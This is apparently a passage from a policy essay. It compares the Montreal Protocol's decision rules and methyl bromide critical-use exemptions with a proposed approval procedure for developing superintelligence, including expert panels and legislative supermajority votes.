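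The panels' findings don't bind anyone. The countries decide whether to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already controls. They have to seek consensus first. If they can't reach it, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

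The treaty's exemptions are closer to the Statement's condition. Developed countries had to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses that the members approve as critical. A government seeking an exemption must show that its farmers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. An expert committee reviews the application and recommends how much to allow, and the member countries decide. As in the Statement, the prohibition is the default and the applicant carries the burden of proof.

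Superintelligence would be a harder case because nobody can yet measure whether a method will control it, and there might be no chance to correct a wrong approval. The committee can check whether another pesticide works and what it costs, and the members can refuse the next application if they made a mistake.

The procedure could still improve a consensus clause. A panel would publish its finding on each application, along with any dissenters' reasons, and the legislature would have to vote within a fixed time. A few experts could no longer block approval alone, and both sides would gain less from controlling the list. But a government eager for superintelligence could approve it against the scientists' advice. The law could make that harder by requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature whenever the panel has not found the method safe.
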